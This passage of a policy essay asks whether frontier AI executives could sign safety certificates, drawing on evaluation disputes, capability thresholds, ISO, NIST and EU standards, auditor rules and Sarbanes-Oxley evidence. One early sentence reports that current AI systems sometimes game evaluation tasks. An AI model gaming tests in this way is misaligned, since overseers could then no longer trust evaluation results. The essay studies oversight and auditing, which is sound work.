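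Gray Swan also keeps its questions private so that they don't end up in models' training data, but this means outsiders can't check the questions for the kind of faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro. Letting an auditor review them in confidence would largely solve this problem.

Conrad Stosz, who leads governance work at the AI research nonprofit Transluce, told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its systems. Mallen thinks evaluations can be very informative. He said researchers now have fairly strong evidence that when current AI systems game a task, they aren't doing it for a long-term goal. Both are probably right, but neither was discussing whether evaluations could meet the standard of proof in a criminal court.

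Broad questions get less consistent answers. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reviews the outside tests in OpenAI's November system card. In biology, Sequitur Research found large improvements over GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio found that some scores rose and others fell, and two leading experts thought the new model was weak at coming up with threats. On cyberattacks, AISI placed it among the most capable models, while the testing company Irregular found no improvement. The testers used different methods, so each could be right about its own results. But accountants want criteria that lead competent people to similar conclusions, and the tests for whether a new model is more dangerous in biology than the last one don't yet meet that standard.

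### What developers write, and what an officer could sign

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level of cyber ability, the highest in its framework (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). An officer could have signed that statement without much worry, because it describes what the company doesn't know and would be false only if the company could rule the ability out.

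The words "cannot rule out" could also have been misleading. If a test had already shown that Astra met the threshold, they would have made a known danger sound like a possible one. A prosecutor would want the dates of the test results and any messages in which staff told the officer about them.

On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level. This is a claim that an ability is present, and an officer could sign it if she had successful runs on file and a definition of "Critical" to compare them with. According to thezvi, OpenAI has since placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the same level. A company has little reason to exaggerate its model's danger in a legal document, since doing so would usually bring extra duties. (In an advertisement it might.)

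An admission of doubt is more useful if it leads to action. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 records that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 would give people significant help with weapons, so it released the model under stronger safeguards. An officer could sign "we could not rule this out, so from 22 May we applied the safeguards in Annex C". An auditor could check whether the company applied those safeguards from that date, whereas the admission alone would give nobody much to act on.

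Anthropic used similar wording in July 2026, when it wrote of Claude Opus 5 that "we treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities", but not CB-2 capabilities. CB-1 means the ability to help people make known chemical or biological weapons, while CB-2 concerns new ones. This wording describes a decision, so an officer could sign it and an auditor could check whether the company had applied the safeguards the decision called for.

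The statement about CB-2 is much harder to sign because it says the model lacks an ability. It rests on limited tests by Anthropic and its experts, who may not have found the best way to use the model. Anthropic acknowledges such doubts. In June, it called the risk that Claude Sonnet 5 would help otherwise incapable people make such weapons limited, but said it was uncertain about the extent. That month it also judged that Mythos 5 hadn't crossed the CB-2 threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

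The threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of companies' documents, records that CB-2 used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams that have expert support. Under version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that greatly helped a competent team without matching the best specialists might have crossed only the old threshold. An officer would therefore need to quote the wording she was using.

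The new wording is also hard to test. A controlled trial would have to compare the model with world-leading specialists, and there are few of them. In practice the company has to ask experts whether M could do what such a specialist does. Their answer is a professional opinion, and if an officer signs it at all, she should sign it as one: "On the evidence in Annex B, and after considering the objections in Annex D, I judge that M had not reached CB-2 on 1 September." If an outsider gets M to show the ability in November, the officer's judgement was wrong, though she may have made it honestly and carefully. But the certificate was false when she signed it if Annex D leaves out an expert who told her in August that M had already reached the threshold.

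## Which AI safety standards could a certificate refer to?

An officer who certifies that M has not reached CB-2 is relying on a threshold that her own company wrote and can change. Her signature would mean more if it referred to a standard written by somebody else, as an accounting certificate does. International standards bodies, the US government and the European Union have each produced something since 2023 that her certificate could refer to. But a standard can support a certificate only if a company could fail to meet it and outsiders could detect the failure.

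Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 October but doesn't finish testing whether it helps people make pathogens until 15 October. Most people would call that careless, but whether it breaks a standard depends on which one the company follows.

### ISO/IEC 42001: a management system with no pass mark

ISO and IEC, two international bodies that write technical standards, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. To earn a certificate, a company must adopt an AI policy, assess its risks, consider how its systems could affect people, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. It must also state in writing which of the 38 controls listed in an annex it applies and why it left out the rest.

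The standard lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it contains no test for M and no level of danger at which a company must stop. The early release is therefore not necessarily a breach. If the company's procedures required the biology tests to come first, an auditor could compare the test log with the release date and report a failure. If the procedures let staff finish tests after a release, the auditor could question whether the risk assessment was adequate, but could not cite a rule about timing.

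Certificates for AI management systems normally last three years, and an auditor visits each year. The public can see the certificate and what it covers but not the auditor's findings, so the auditor is usually the only outsider who could notice a problem. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the firms that issue these certificates, including what their auditors must know about AI. It should make certificates from different firms more comparable, though auditors still examine the management system and not the model.

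Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, an assessment firm, had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001. The breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 are consistent with the certificate, which did not guarantee that a test network would be secure. Similarly, a company can adopt the COSO framework and still record a sale too early. An executive could truthfully sign a statement that her company holds the certificate, and anyone could check it, but a reader would learn very little about M.

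### A framework that nobody can fail

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after Congress told it to write one. The framework is voluntary and divides risk management into four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (identify risks in context), measure (test and track them) and manage (decide what to do about them). Under "measure", a company should show that a system is safe and that its remaining risk is within the company's risk tolerance. The framework explicitly doesn't prescribe that tolerance. If it did, this part of the framework would be close to a safety standard.

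NIST doesn't certify companies against the framework either, so no company can fail it. The developer that released M early could say that it had been measuring and managing throughout. NIST's framework does have some legal use in California, where large developers must already describe in their own published frameworks how they align with recognised risk-management standards, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). An officer could sign such a description, but "we align with the NIST framework" would be hard to disprove unless the company listed the practices it had adopted.

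More precise work may come from the Commerce Department's AI centre at NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask what standards work the centre is doing and whether changes in staff and leadership have weakened it.

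On 24 November 2026 the centre asked for public comment on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The topic is well chosen because trials of whether a model helps beginners have been hard to interpret. If the draft is finalized, an executive could certify that her company's trial had followed a published method, and another expert could check whether it had. She would still need a separate rule for how much uplift is too much.

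Other American projects are at an earlier stage. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, one of six task groups in NIST's AI consortium of companies, universities and other organisations will write "zero drafts" of standards for testing AI. NIST will then hand these drafts to private standards bodies, which must take them through their own procedures. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that the agency had published no records of the consortium's earlier meetings, goals or accomplishments. The centre also began an initiative in February 2026 on standards for AI agents, which act on their own for long periods. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* promises research and guidelines but leaves the standards largely to industry.

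The government may know much more about testing than it has published. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, some of them unreleased, by May 2026. In August the White House met the leading AI companies to settle a new framework for frontier models, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government was not publishing it. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) also describes a process with many confidential details. An executive could certify to the government that she had followed confidential rules, and officials could check, but the public could not know what she had promised.

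### How the EU ties a signature to a standard

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, already connects a signature to a technical standard. It does so for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, by a method that the EU has long used for products such as toys and lifts:

1. The Act sets a requirement in general terms, for instance that a system have an "appropriate level of accuracy".
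2. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard that turns the requirement into technical detail.
3. If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The document is then a "harmonised standard".
4. A company that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity". Regulators presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers, and it is up to them to show otherwise.
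5. Before the system goes on the market, someone at the company signs an EU declaration of conformity.

The declaration states that the system conforms with the Act and that the company issues it under its sole responsibility. It also lists any harmonised standards the company relied on, and gives the signer's name and job. The company keeps the declaration and the technical documents behind it for ten years. If it breaks its duties, it can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. So the EU has a signer, a claim, evidence and a penalty, with a place reserved for the criteria. (The signer needn't be a senior executive, and the fine falls on the company.)

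The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in 2023 to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. They could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because it lets an organisation judge risk largely by its own objectives, while the EU AI Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and rights. The Act's duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect a few days earlier postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in July. Systems for sensitive uses such as hiring now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. AI built into products that EU safety law already covers has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

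Lawmakers didn't strictly have to wait, because harmonised standards are optional under the Act. A company could have shown by other means that its system was accurate enough, and the Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies fail to produce standards. But the person signing would have had to decide what "appropriate" meant and hope that regulators agreed. The EU postponed the certificate requirement even though the form of the certificate was ready, which is some of the best recent evidence for the view that signatures should follow standards. It is weaker evidence that waiting works, since the standards weren't finished in time for the original date.

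Even complete standards for high-risk systems would not cover what M can do with pathogens. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use. It sets separate duties for general-purpose models, and nobody signs a declaration of conformity for those models.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a standard for catastrophic risk. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote it, with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of the most capable models, which the EU AI Act says pose "systemic risk". The chapter describes how those providers can meet the Act's requirements to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

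Several of its requirements are specific enough to break:

- Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattack, and harmful manipulation.
- It must complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the EU market.
- It must have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless the model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier one or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.
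- It must give its safety framework, and a report on each model, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- It must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of the model's involvement.

The early release of M in Europe would breach these rules, even if the company's own procedures allowed it. The AI Office would have the report on M and could ask for the test records. A journalist or a rival probably couldn't establish the breach, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risk.

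The chapter lets each company set its own limits on acceptable risk, provided it follows a procedure. Each signatory must define measurable tiers of risk, explain which tiers it finds acceptable, allow a safety margin, and not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. Two developers could set quite different limits for help with pathogens and both follow the Code. The AI Office can challenge a limit that looks too lax, but the chapter contains no number or common threshold for the office to apply.

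The Code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard. A company that follows it can cite it to show that it meets the Act, but gets no presumption of conformity, and the Code states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show by other means that it does. From August 2026 the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act. A breach of the Code would be evidence in such a case rather than an offence in itself.

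An American legislature could draw on the Code for statements that executives would sign, such as "We completed the risk assessment that the Code requires before we released M." That statement has a date, a list of subjects and an outside author, and it would have been false on 1 October.

### What an auditor could conclude

Two audits against the same standard can deserve very different amounts of trust. An auditor may read the documents a company sends her, or spend months inside the company interviewing staff and examining its computers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know which kind of audit they are getting. The lead author, Miles Brundage, runs AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of frontier AI.

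| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Recommendation in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly something about a particular system, relying heavily on what the company tells her | Starting point for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | Something about the company's risks as a whole, with more access to non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
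| AAL-3 | Something about the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible, so fund research and try early pilots |
| AAL-4 | All of that, and that the company has not deceived her in any way that matters | Not yet feasible, with pilots to follow those for AAL-3 |

If the developer's staff altered the date on M's biology tests, an auditor working at AAL-1 might well accept the altered log. At AAL-2 she would have a better chance of comparing it with minutes or with what the testers told her. Only at AAL-4 could she rule out that the company had arranged the evidence to fool her, and Brundage and colleagues think nobody can yet do that. This matters for executive certification because the law is most concerned with the executive who lies. (Financial audits don't rule out fraud either, as McKesson & Robbins showed, but financial auditors have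 had decades to learn where to look.)

AI Assurance Levels (AALs) measure confidence in an audit's findings, not safety. An excellent audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a model is dangerous. If a certificate said only "AAL-2", readers wouldn't know what the auditor had compared the company with. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check companies' claims and to compare companies' practices with their own policies, the law and industry best practices, so an AAL has to be used with some other standard.

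They also think an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They would have each report state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of these stops being true. The same rule could apply to audits cited in an executive's yearly certificate. If she cites an audit from March, she should have to say whether any of its assumptions has stopped being true since then.

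AVERI is not neutral on whether there should be more auditing. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), its funders include the verification group Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has its own certification for AI agents. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or certify products. These interests don't make the levels wrong, and the admission that half of the levels are out of reach makes the paper more credible.

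### Six signatures at the White House

Besides the president, six executives signed the voluntary accord of 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of control and audit:

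1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

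The layers resemble the arrangements for company accounts, with management's controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But the accord has no counterpart to accounting rules. The National Law Review notes that the accord sets no technical standards, testing methods, auditor qualifications or independence rules, and doesn't require anyone to publish an audit report. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor.

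The early release of M would be consistent with the accord, which requires monitoring but doesn't require any test before a release. The six executives promised that their companies would do certain things, but they haven't certified anything, since a promise is false only if the person making it never meant to keep it. If each of them signed a statement a year from now that all four layers had been working since a given date, that would be an executive certification, and it would make sense to compare it with the outside auditor's report.

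Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour, because the accord doesn't say who is qualified to assess them or how to handle conflicts of interest. She is right about this gap, though her firm sells AI assurance and certified Anthropic, so she would gain from rules that favour accredited assessors. She also describes one attempt to fill part of the gap, in which the AICPA and AIUC combine SOC 2, an established report on a company's security controls, with technical tests of AI agents that assessors repeat every quarter. An officer could cite the date an agent last passed those tests.

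The companies promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. A standard that six rivals agreed on would be harder for any one of them to loosen than its own framework. But if they wrote it without public comment, it wouldn't meet the SEC's test for a recognised framework, and they would all benefit from keeping it easy to meet. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) points out that AI companies risk breaking antitrust law when they share information on safety practices directly, so a government or private body may have to pass the information between them.

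### California regulates the auditors first

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the idea behind California's SB 53 as trusting companies, which have much of the expertise, to choose their practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two more laws about the people who do the checking.

AB 1405 covers anyone who audits the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law on AI. From 1 January 2029, according to Mondaq, nobody may do such an audit in California without registering. An auditor may not evaluate her own earlier work or have an interest that would be expected to impair her objectivity. She may not assign anyone to the audit who was materially responsible for its subject at the company within the past 12 months. In her report, she must give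 its scope, results and limitations, state whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and include a signed and dated statement of compliance.

SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, in which the state designates qualified auditors as independent verification organisations. They must show that they can assess AI risks and identify suitable metrics and methods, and report yearly on their standards, governance and funding. The state has to let companies reuse earlier work, such as an audit under ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework, after someone checks what it doesn't cover.

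An earlier version of the law, described in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), would have set up a California AI Standards and Safety Commission. According to the California Assembly analysis, the commission would have published minimum standards, based on what California law requires, and advanced standards for systems that go well beyond those requirements. In the law as Mondaq describes it, the state's Government Operations Agency instead writes criteria for verifiers, who bring their own methods for judging models. California will therefore decide who is competent to judge models before it has decided what standards to judge them against.

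Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, so the developer of M could choose not to. If it did hire one, the auditor's report would have to mention any company rule that the early release had broken. Illinois goes further and will require yearly compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. California encourages audits instead. If someone sues a company over harm from its model, the company's having had an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

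Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought their deadlines forward. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verifiers and until 1 December 2027 for its work on the register of auditors. Newsom also asked for expert advice by 16 November on whether to place verifiers inside AI companies, have them check those companies' frameworks and risk reports, and require a "kill switch" to shut down a model.

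The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards and that outsiders test and verify companies' work through training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed verifiers would turn those standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A regulator could then learn that the company released M before its tests were done, even if the company didn't disclose it. The report also recommends that companies report critical incidents within 48 hours rather than 15 days.

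This is the closest thing in the United States to a plan for criteria that an executive could certify against, but it is only advice. The legislature would have to pass it, and the state would then have to write the standards.

A register of AI assurers doesn't by itself make AI assurance a profession. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, says the bodies overseeing assurers would also need, among other things, an agreed set of skills, regular checks of competence, peer review, and published disciplinary decisions.

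### Who hires the verifier?

Under most of these plans, the developer chooses and pays the firm that judges it. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from August 2026, calls this a key design flaw in verification by private organisations, since a verifier that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The essay cites the FRONTIER Act, a pilot in Connecticut with up to five verifiers, and SB 813, which it says had failed that session. Newsom signed SB 813 a few weeks later, after lawmakers had weakened it. The version the essay describes would have shielded developers from liability if they met a verifier's standards, much as Ball had proposed. The final law makes an audit merely relevant in court, so a lenient verifier does less damage, but developers also have less reason to hire any verifier.

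The problem would remain even if every verifier were honest. Suppose each has a 20% chance of mistakenly passing an unsafe model, and their errors are independent. If a developer can try three verifiers and publish only the best result, the chance that at least one passes the model rises from 20% to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. With five, it is about 67%. The real increase would be smaller, because verifiers that use similar methods would tend to make the same mistakes. But an independent verifier's approval is still much weaker evidence of safety if nobody knows how many others the developer asked.

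According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, and other evaluators had told Bauer-Kahan much the same. An auditor could give in to that pressure just by softening a sentence in the summary, without falsifying a result.

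The California report suggests that the state consider assigning verifiers to companies and revoking the licences of any that lose their independence. One of its four expert advisers was Gillian Hadfield, who developed much of the theory behind letting private regulators compete for developers' business. Assignment would stop the developer in the example from shopping around, since it would get one opinion and have to accept it. It would also reduce the competition between methods that supporters of private verifiers value, and the state would need to know enough to match verifiers with models.

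Others would change how verifiers are paid. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic has called for pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for evaluators. If every developer paid into a fund that a third party spent, a verifier could fail M without losing a fee. Brundage and colleagues also want limits on staff moving between auditing firms and AI companies, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB.

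AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the risk from M would lose its own money when M caused harm, whereas a verifier risks mainly its reputation. Insurance should work well for harms that happen often enough for insurers to learn from, but it may work badly for the rare catastrophes that frontier laws are mostly about. An insurer whose policy is capped at $1 billion loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $1 trillion, so it has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond $1 billion.

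Better incentives would not settle what a verifier should look for. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by a Fathom author, describes verification as an independent crash test of the product, not an audit of whether a lab kept its word. A car crash test works because someone has specified the speed, the barrier and the dummies. A verifier can use existing standards for the more limited job of checking whether a lab kept its word.

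### What the standards fix so far

| What a certificate would need | State at the end of November 2026 | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for a company's AI management system | Fixed | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Requirements for firms that certify such systems | Fixed | ISO/IEC 42006 |
| A form of signed declaration with legal effect | Fixed for the EU's high-risk systems, though the duty to sign starts in December 2027 at the earliest | EU AI Act |
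| A list of catastrophic risks to assess, and a rule that assessment comes before release | Partly fixed: specific, but voluntary and European | EU Code of Practice |
| Technical standards behind the EU declaration | Partly fixed: late | CEN and CENELEC |
| Methods for measuring uplift | Partly fixed: a draft open for comment | CAISSI |
| Independence rules for auditors | Partly fixed: California has a law, and registration becomes compulsory in 2029 | AB 1405 |
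| A scale for how much to trust an audit | Partly fixed: a proposal, with the top two levels not yet feasible | Brundage and colleagues |
| Common thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Missing: each developer sets its own | None |
| An acceptable level of catastrophic risk | Missing | None |
| A way to stop developers choosing lenient verifiers | Missing: California's advisers suggest that the state consider assigning them | None |

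## Does certification change conduct or breed box-ticking?

If a legislature made AI executives certify before the missing standards existed, each company would have to decide for itself what its officers' signatures meant. Critics expect this would produce a lot of paperwork and little safety. Scholars have described how this happens, and there is evidence on how far it happened under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and two newer rules backed by weaker standards.

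### How a vague duty turns into a file of documents

Suppose a law tells developers to "take adequate measures against catastrophic risk" and requires each chief executive to certify compliance every year. Nobody can say what "adequate" means, so the company's lawyers look for evidence they could show a court. They set up a safety committee, write a policy, give every employee an hour of training and log who attended. Other developers copy them, partly because a company without a committee would look careless. A few years later a regulator, who can't measure catastrophic risk either, asks to see the committee's minutes, and a judge accepts the minutes, the policy and the log as proof of adequate measures. In practice, complying now means having those documents, though nobody has shown that they make a model safer.

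The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers but didn't define it. In *Working Law* (2016), Lauren Edelman, a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes how employers responded with equal-opportunity offices, written policies, complaint procedures and diversity training. She called these "symbolic structures" because they signal respect for the law whether or not they change how managers treat people. Judges gradually came to accept them as evidence of compliance. Edelman called this process "legal endogeneity", meaning that organisations help shape the meaning of the laws that are supposed to govern them.

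Edelman and several colleagues studied 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred more over time to symbolic structures such as complaints offices, and were most likely to defer when a case depended on something about the employer that they couldn't observe. A judge can't observe whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, so an AI case would invite the same deference. Edelman didn't think symbolic structures were always ineffective. A stubborn person in charge of a complaints office may get things changed, but a judge who asks only whether the office exists won't learn whether that has happened.

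Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, wrote *The Audit Society* (1997) about Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. An auditor can't easily tell whether a university teaches well, so she checks the university's system for monitoring its teaching. Power called this the "control of control". The university has to make itself auditable by creating records for her to check.

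Power thought auditing could go wrong in two opposite ways. In "decoupling", a few specialists keep the auditor satisfied while everyone else works as before. In "colonization", the audit reshapes the work, and people do what they can document. An AI company with the first problem would have a compliance team writing reports that its researchers never read. At a company with the second, researchers would run the tests that produce tidy scores and drop the open-ended one that might have found something worse. Both companies could pass an audit, and Power's subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, refers to audits that reassure everyone without establishing very much.

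### Each layer signs for the one above

A chief executive can't check what thousands of people did, so many public companies use sub-certification, in which managers sign statements that support the officers' own. At the company that recorded machine sales a quarter early, a regional manager might certify that every December sale in his region had a delivery receipt. The sales director would rely on the regional managers' statements when signing her own, and the finance chief would rely on hers.

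Sub-certification can alert senior executives to problems. A manager who has to sign will probably check the receipts first, and if he refuses or adds an exception, someone above him has to deal with it. But the signed certifications also protect senior executives. If a prosecutor claims that the chief executive knew about the early sales, she can produce certifications in which her managers stated that there weren't any.

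Bad news also gets lost on its way up the company. If a tester's warning about M has to pass through four managers, and each passes it on 80% of the time, the chief executive has about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of hearing it. This can happen without anyone lying. The tester writes that he had only four days for the biology tests, his team leader signs that the tests are complete, and the head of safety signs that the company followed its framework. Each statement may be true to the best of the signer's knowledge. The company could avoid most of the loss by attaching the tester's unedited statement to every certificate above his.

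### Does signing make people honest?

For some years, the best-known evidence that certification changes conduct was a 2012 paper by Lisa Shu and four colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It reported that people gave more honest figures if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, than at the bottom. One of the tests used mileage figures from customers of a car insurer. In 2020 all five researchers, with two others, published six new experiments that found no such effect. The next year, other researchers presented strong evidence that somebody had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper. The insurance test compared only two places to sign, so even sound data wouldn't have shown whether signing works better than not signing.

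Blazer and Coglianese, in their proposal for aircraft makers in The Regulatory Review, relied on surveys instead. In a 2006 survey, 68% of auditors said the certification requirement had improved the integrity of financial reporting. One recalled how easy it used to be for people to say they hadn't been involved. In a similar survey of company directors, one said "now the CEO also wants a good audit".

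The people in these surveys had watched executives at work before and after the law changed, so their answers are good evidence that executives paid more attention, but weaker evidence that the accounts improved. Auditors also earned a lot of money from Sarbanes-Oxley. And Congress had introduced the certificates, the audits of controls, a new oversight board and longer prison terms all at once, so anyone who credited the certificates had to guess how much of the effect was theirs.

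### The summer of 2002: a signature without a new audit

On 27 June 2002, five weeks before Sarbanes-Oxley became law, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate, or to explain under oath why they couldn't. It didn't order new audits or reports on controls, so this was close to a test of the signature alone.

Researchers calculated each company's "abnormal return", the part of a change in its share price that general market movements don't explain. If a share that normally moves with the market rises 1.5% on a day when the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is 0.5%, or 50 basis points. A positive abnormal return on the day an executive signs suggests that investors learned something good.

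*Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) studied the 688 companies that had to certify by 14 August. It found that certification was a "non-event" for companies that signed, as was missing the deadline for those that didn't. Haslem's explanation, in Yeager (2007), *FSU researcher*, was that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad". More than 95% signed in time, and the rest were bankrupt or in well-publicised trouble over their accounts. A signature tells investors very little when nearly everyone signs and they can already guess who won't. The half-dozen or so frontier AI developers would probably all sign too.

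But *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reports positive abnormal returns, on average, for companies whose officers certified under the same order. Hirtle (2005), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, also found gains among 40 companies that owned banks. On the days these companies certified, their abnormal returns averaged only 0.2% to 0.3%, which could easily have been chance. The first two to certify, on 31 July, gained 2.2% to 2.45%. Shares in companies that hadn't yet certified also rose that day, and Hirtle thinks investors inferred that these companies would certify too. When she added each company's gain on 31 July to its gain on its own certification day, the total came to between 0.85% and 1%.

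Hirtle compared these companies with the 25 next-largest bank owners, which the order didn't cover, and found no significant gain among those 25. That makes it less likely that her result reflects general good news about banks, though it still depends heavily on a single day.

Hirtle suggests that certification mattered more for banks because outsiders find it hard to judge what a bank owns. AI developers are at least as hard to judge from outside, which favours certification. But a bank's chief executive could find out whether the accounts were right, and the Federal Reserve was already spot-checking bank companies' figures. An AI executive who certified that her model was safe could not find out whether that was true, and no regulator would already be spot-checking her claims.

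Zhang and Wiersema (2009) argue in *Stock market reaction to CEO certification* that a chief executive's background also affects how much investors believe her certification.

None of these studies shows whether signing changed anyone's conduct. The order covered annual accounts for 2001, which most companies had finished months earlier, and quarterly accounts for 2002. Many of Hirtle's banks filed their second-quarter reports on the day they certified, so they could still have corrected them, but the key figures matched those the banks had already announced. Either the figures were right all along, or signing didn't prompt anyone to correct them. *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) addresses conduct more directly, reporting that companies whose officers certified voluntarily were less likely to manipulate their earnings upwards. But companies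 that were already careful may have been the ones that volunteered, in which case certification reflected good conduct rather than causing it.

### Weak controls that passed an audit

From 2004, section 404 also required companies to report on their controls and larger companies to have an auditor check them. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had to correct their accounts and had weak controls when the errors occurred. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness in that period. Most of the others had told investors that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed. The share that reported a weakness fell over time.

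Companies were less likely to admit weaknesses in their internal controls if they were large, needed outside funding, used one of the biggest audit firms or paid their auditor more for other work. They were more likely to admit them if the auditor put in more effort or if the company had recently changed its auditor or managers. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* compares 56 companies that admitted weaknesses only in amended reports with 344 that admitted them the first time, and finds much the same pattern for size, big audit firms and fees for other work. So a certificate backed by an audit can still fail where managers have most to lose by admitting a problem, as they likely do at an AI company about to raise money or release its best model.

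The 32.4% figure does not show how well the law works overall, for two reasons. First, a weakness is much easier to see once the accounts have turned out to be wrong. Second, Rice and Weber's sample includes only companies that had to correct their accounts, so it leaves out any that fixed their controls in time because they had a duty to report.

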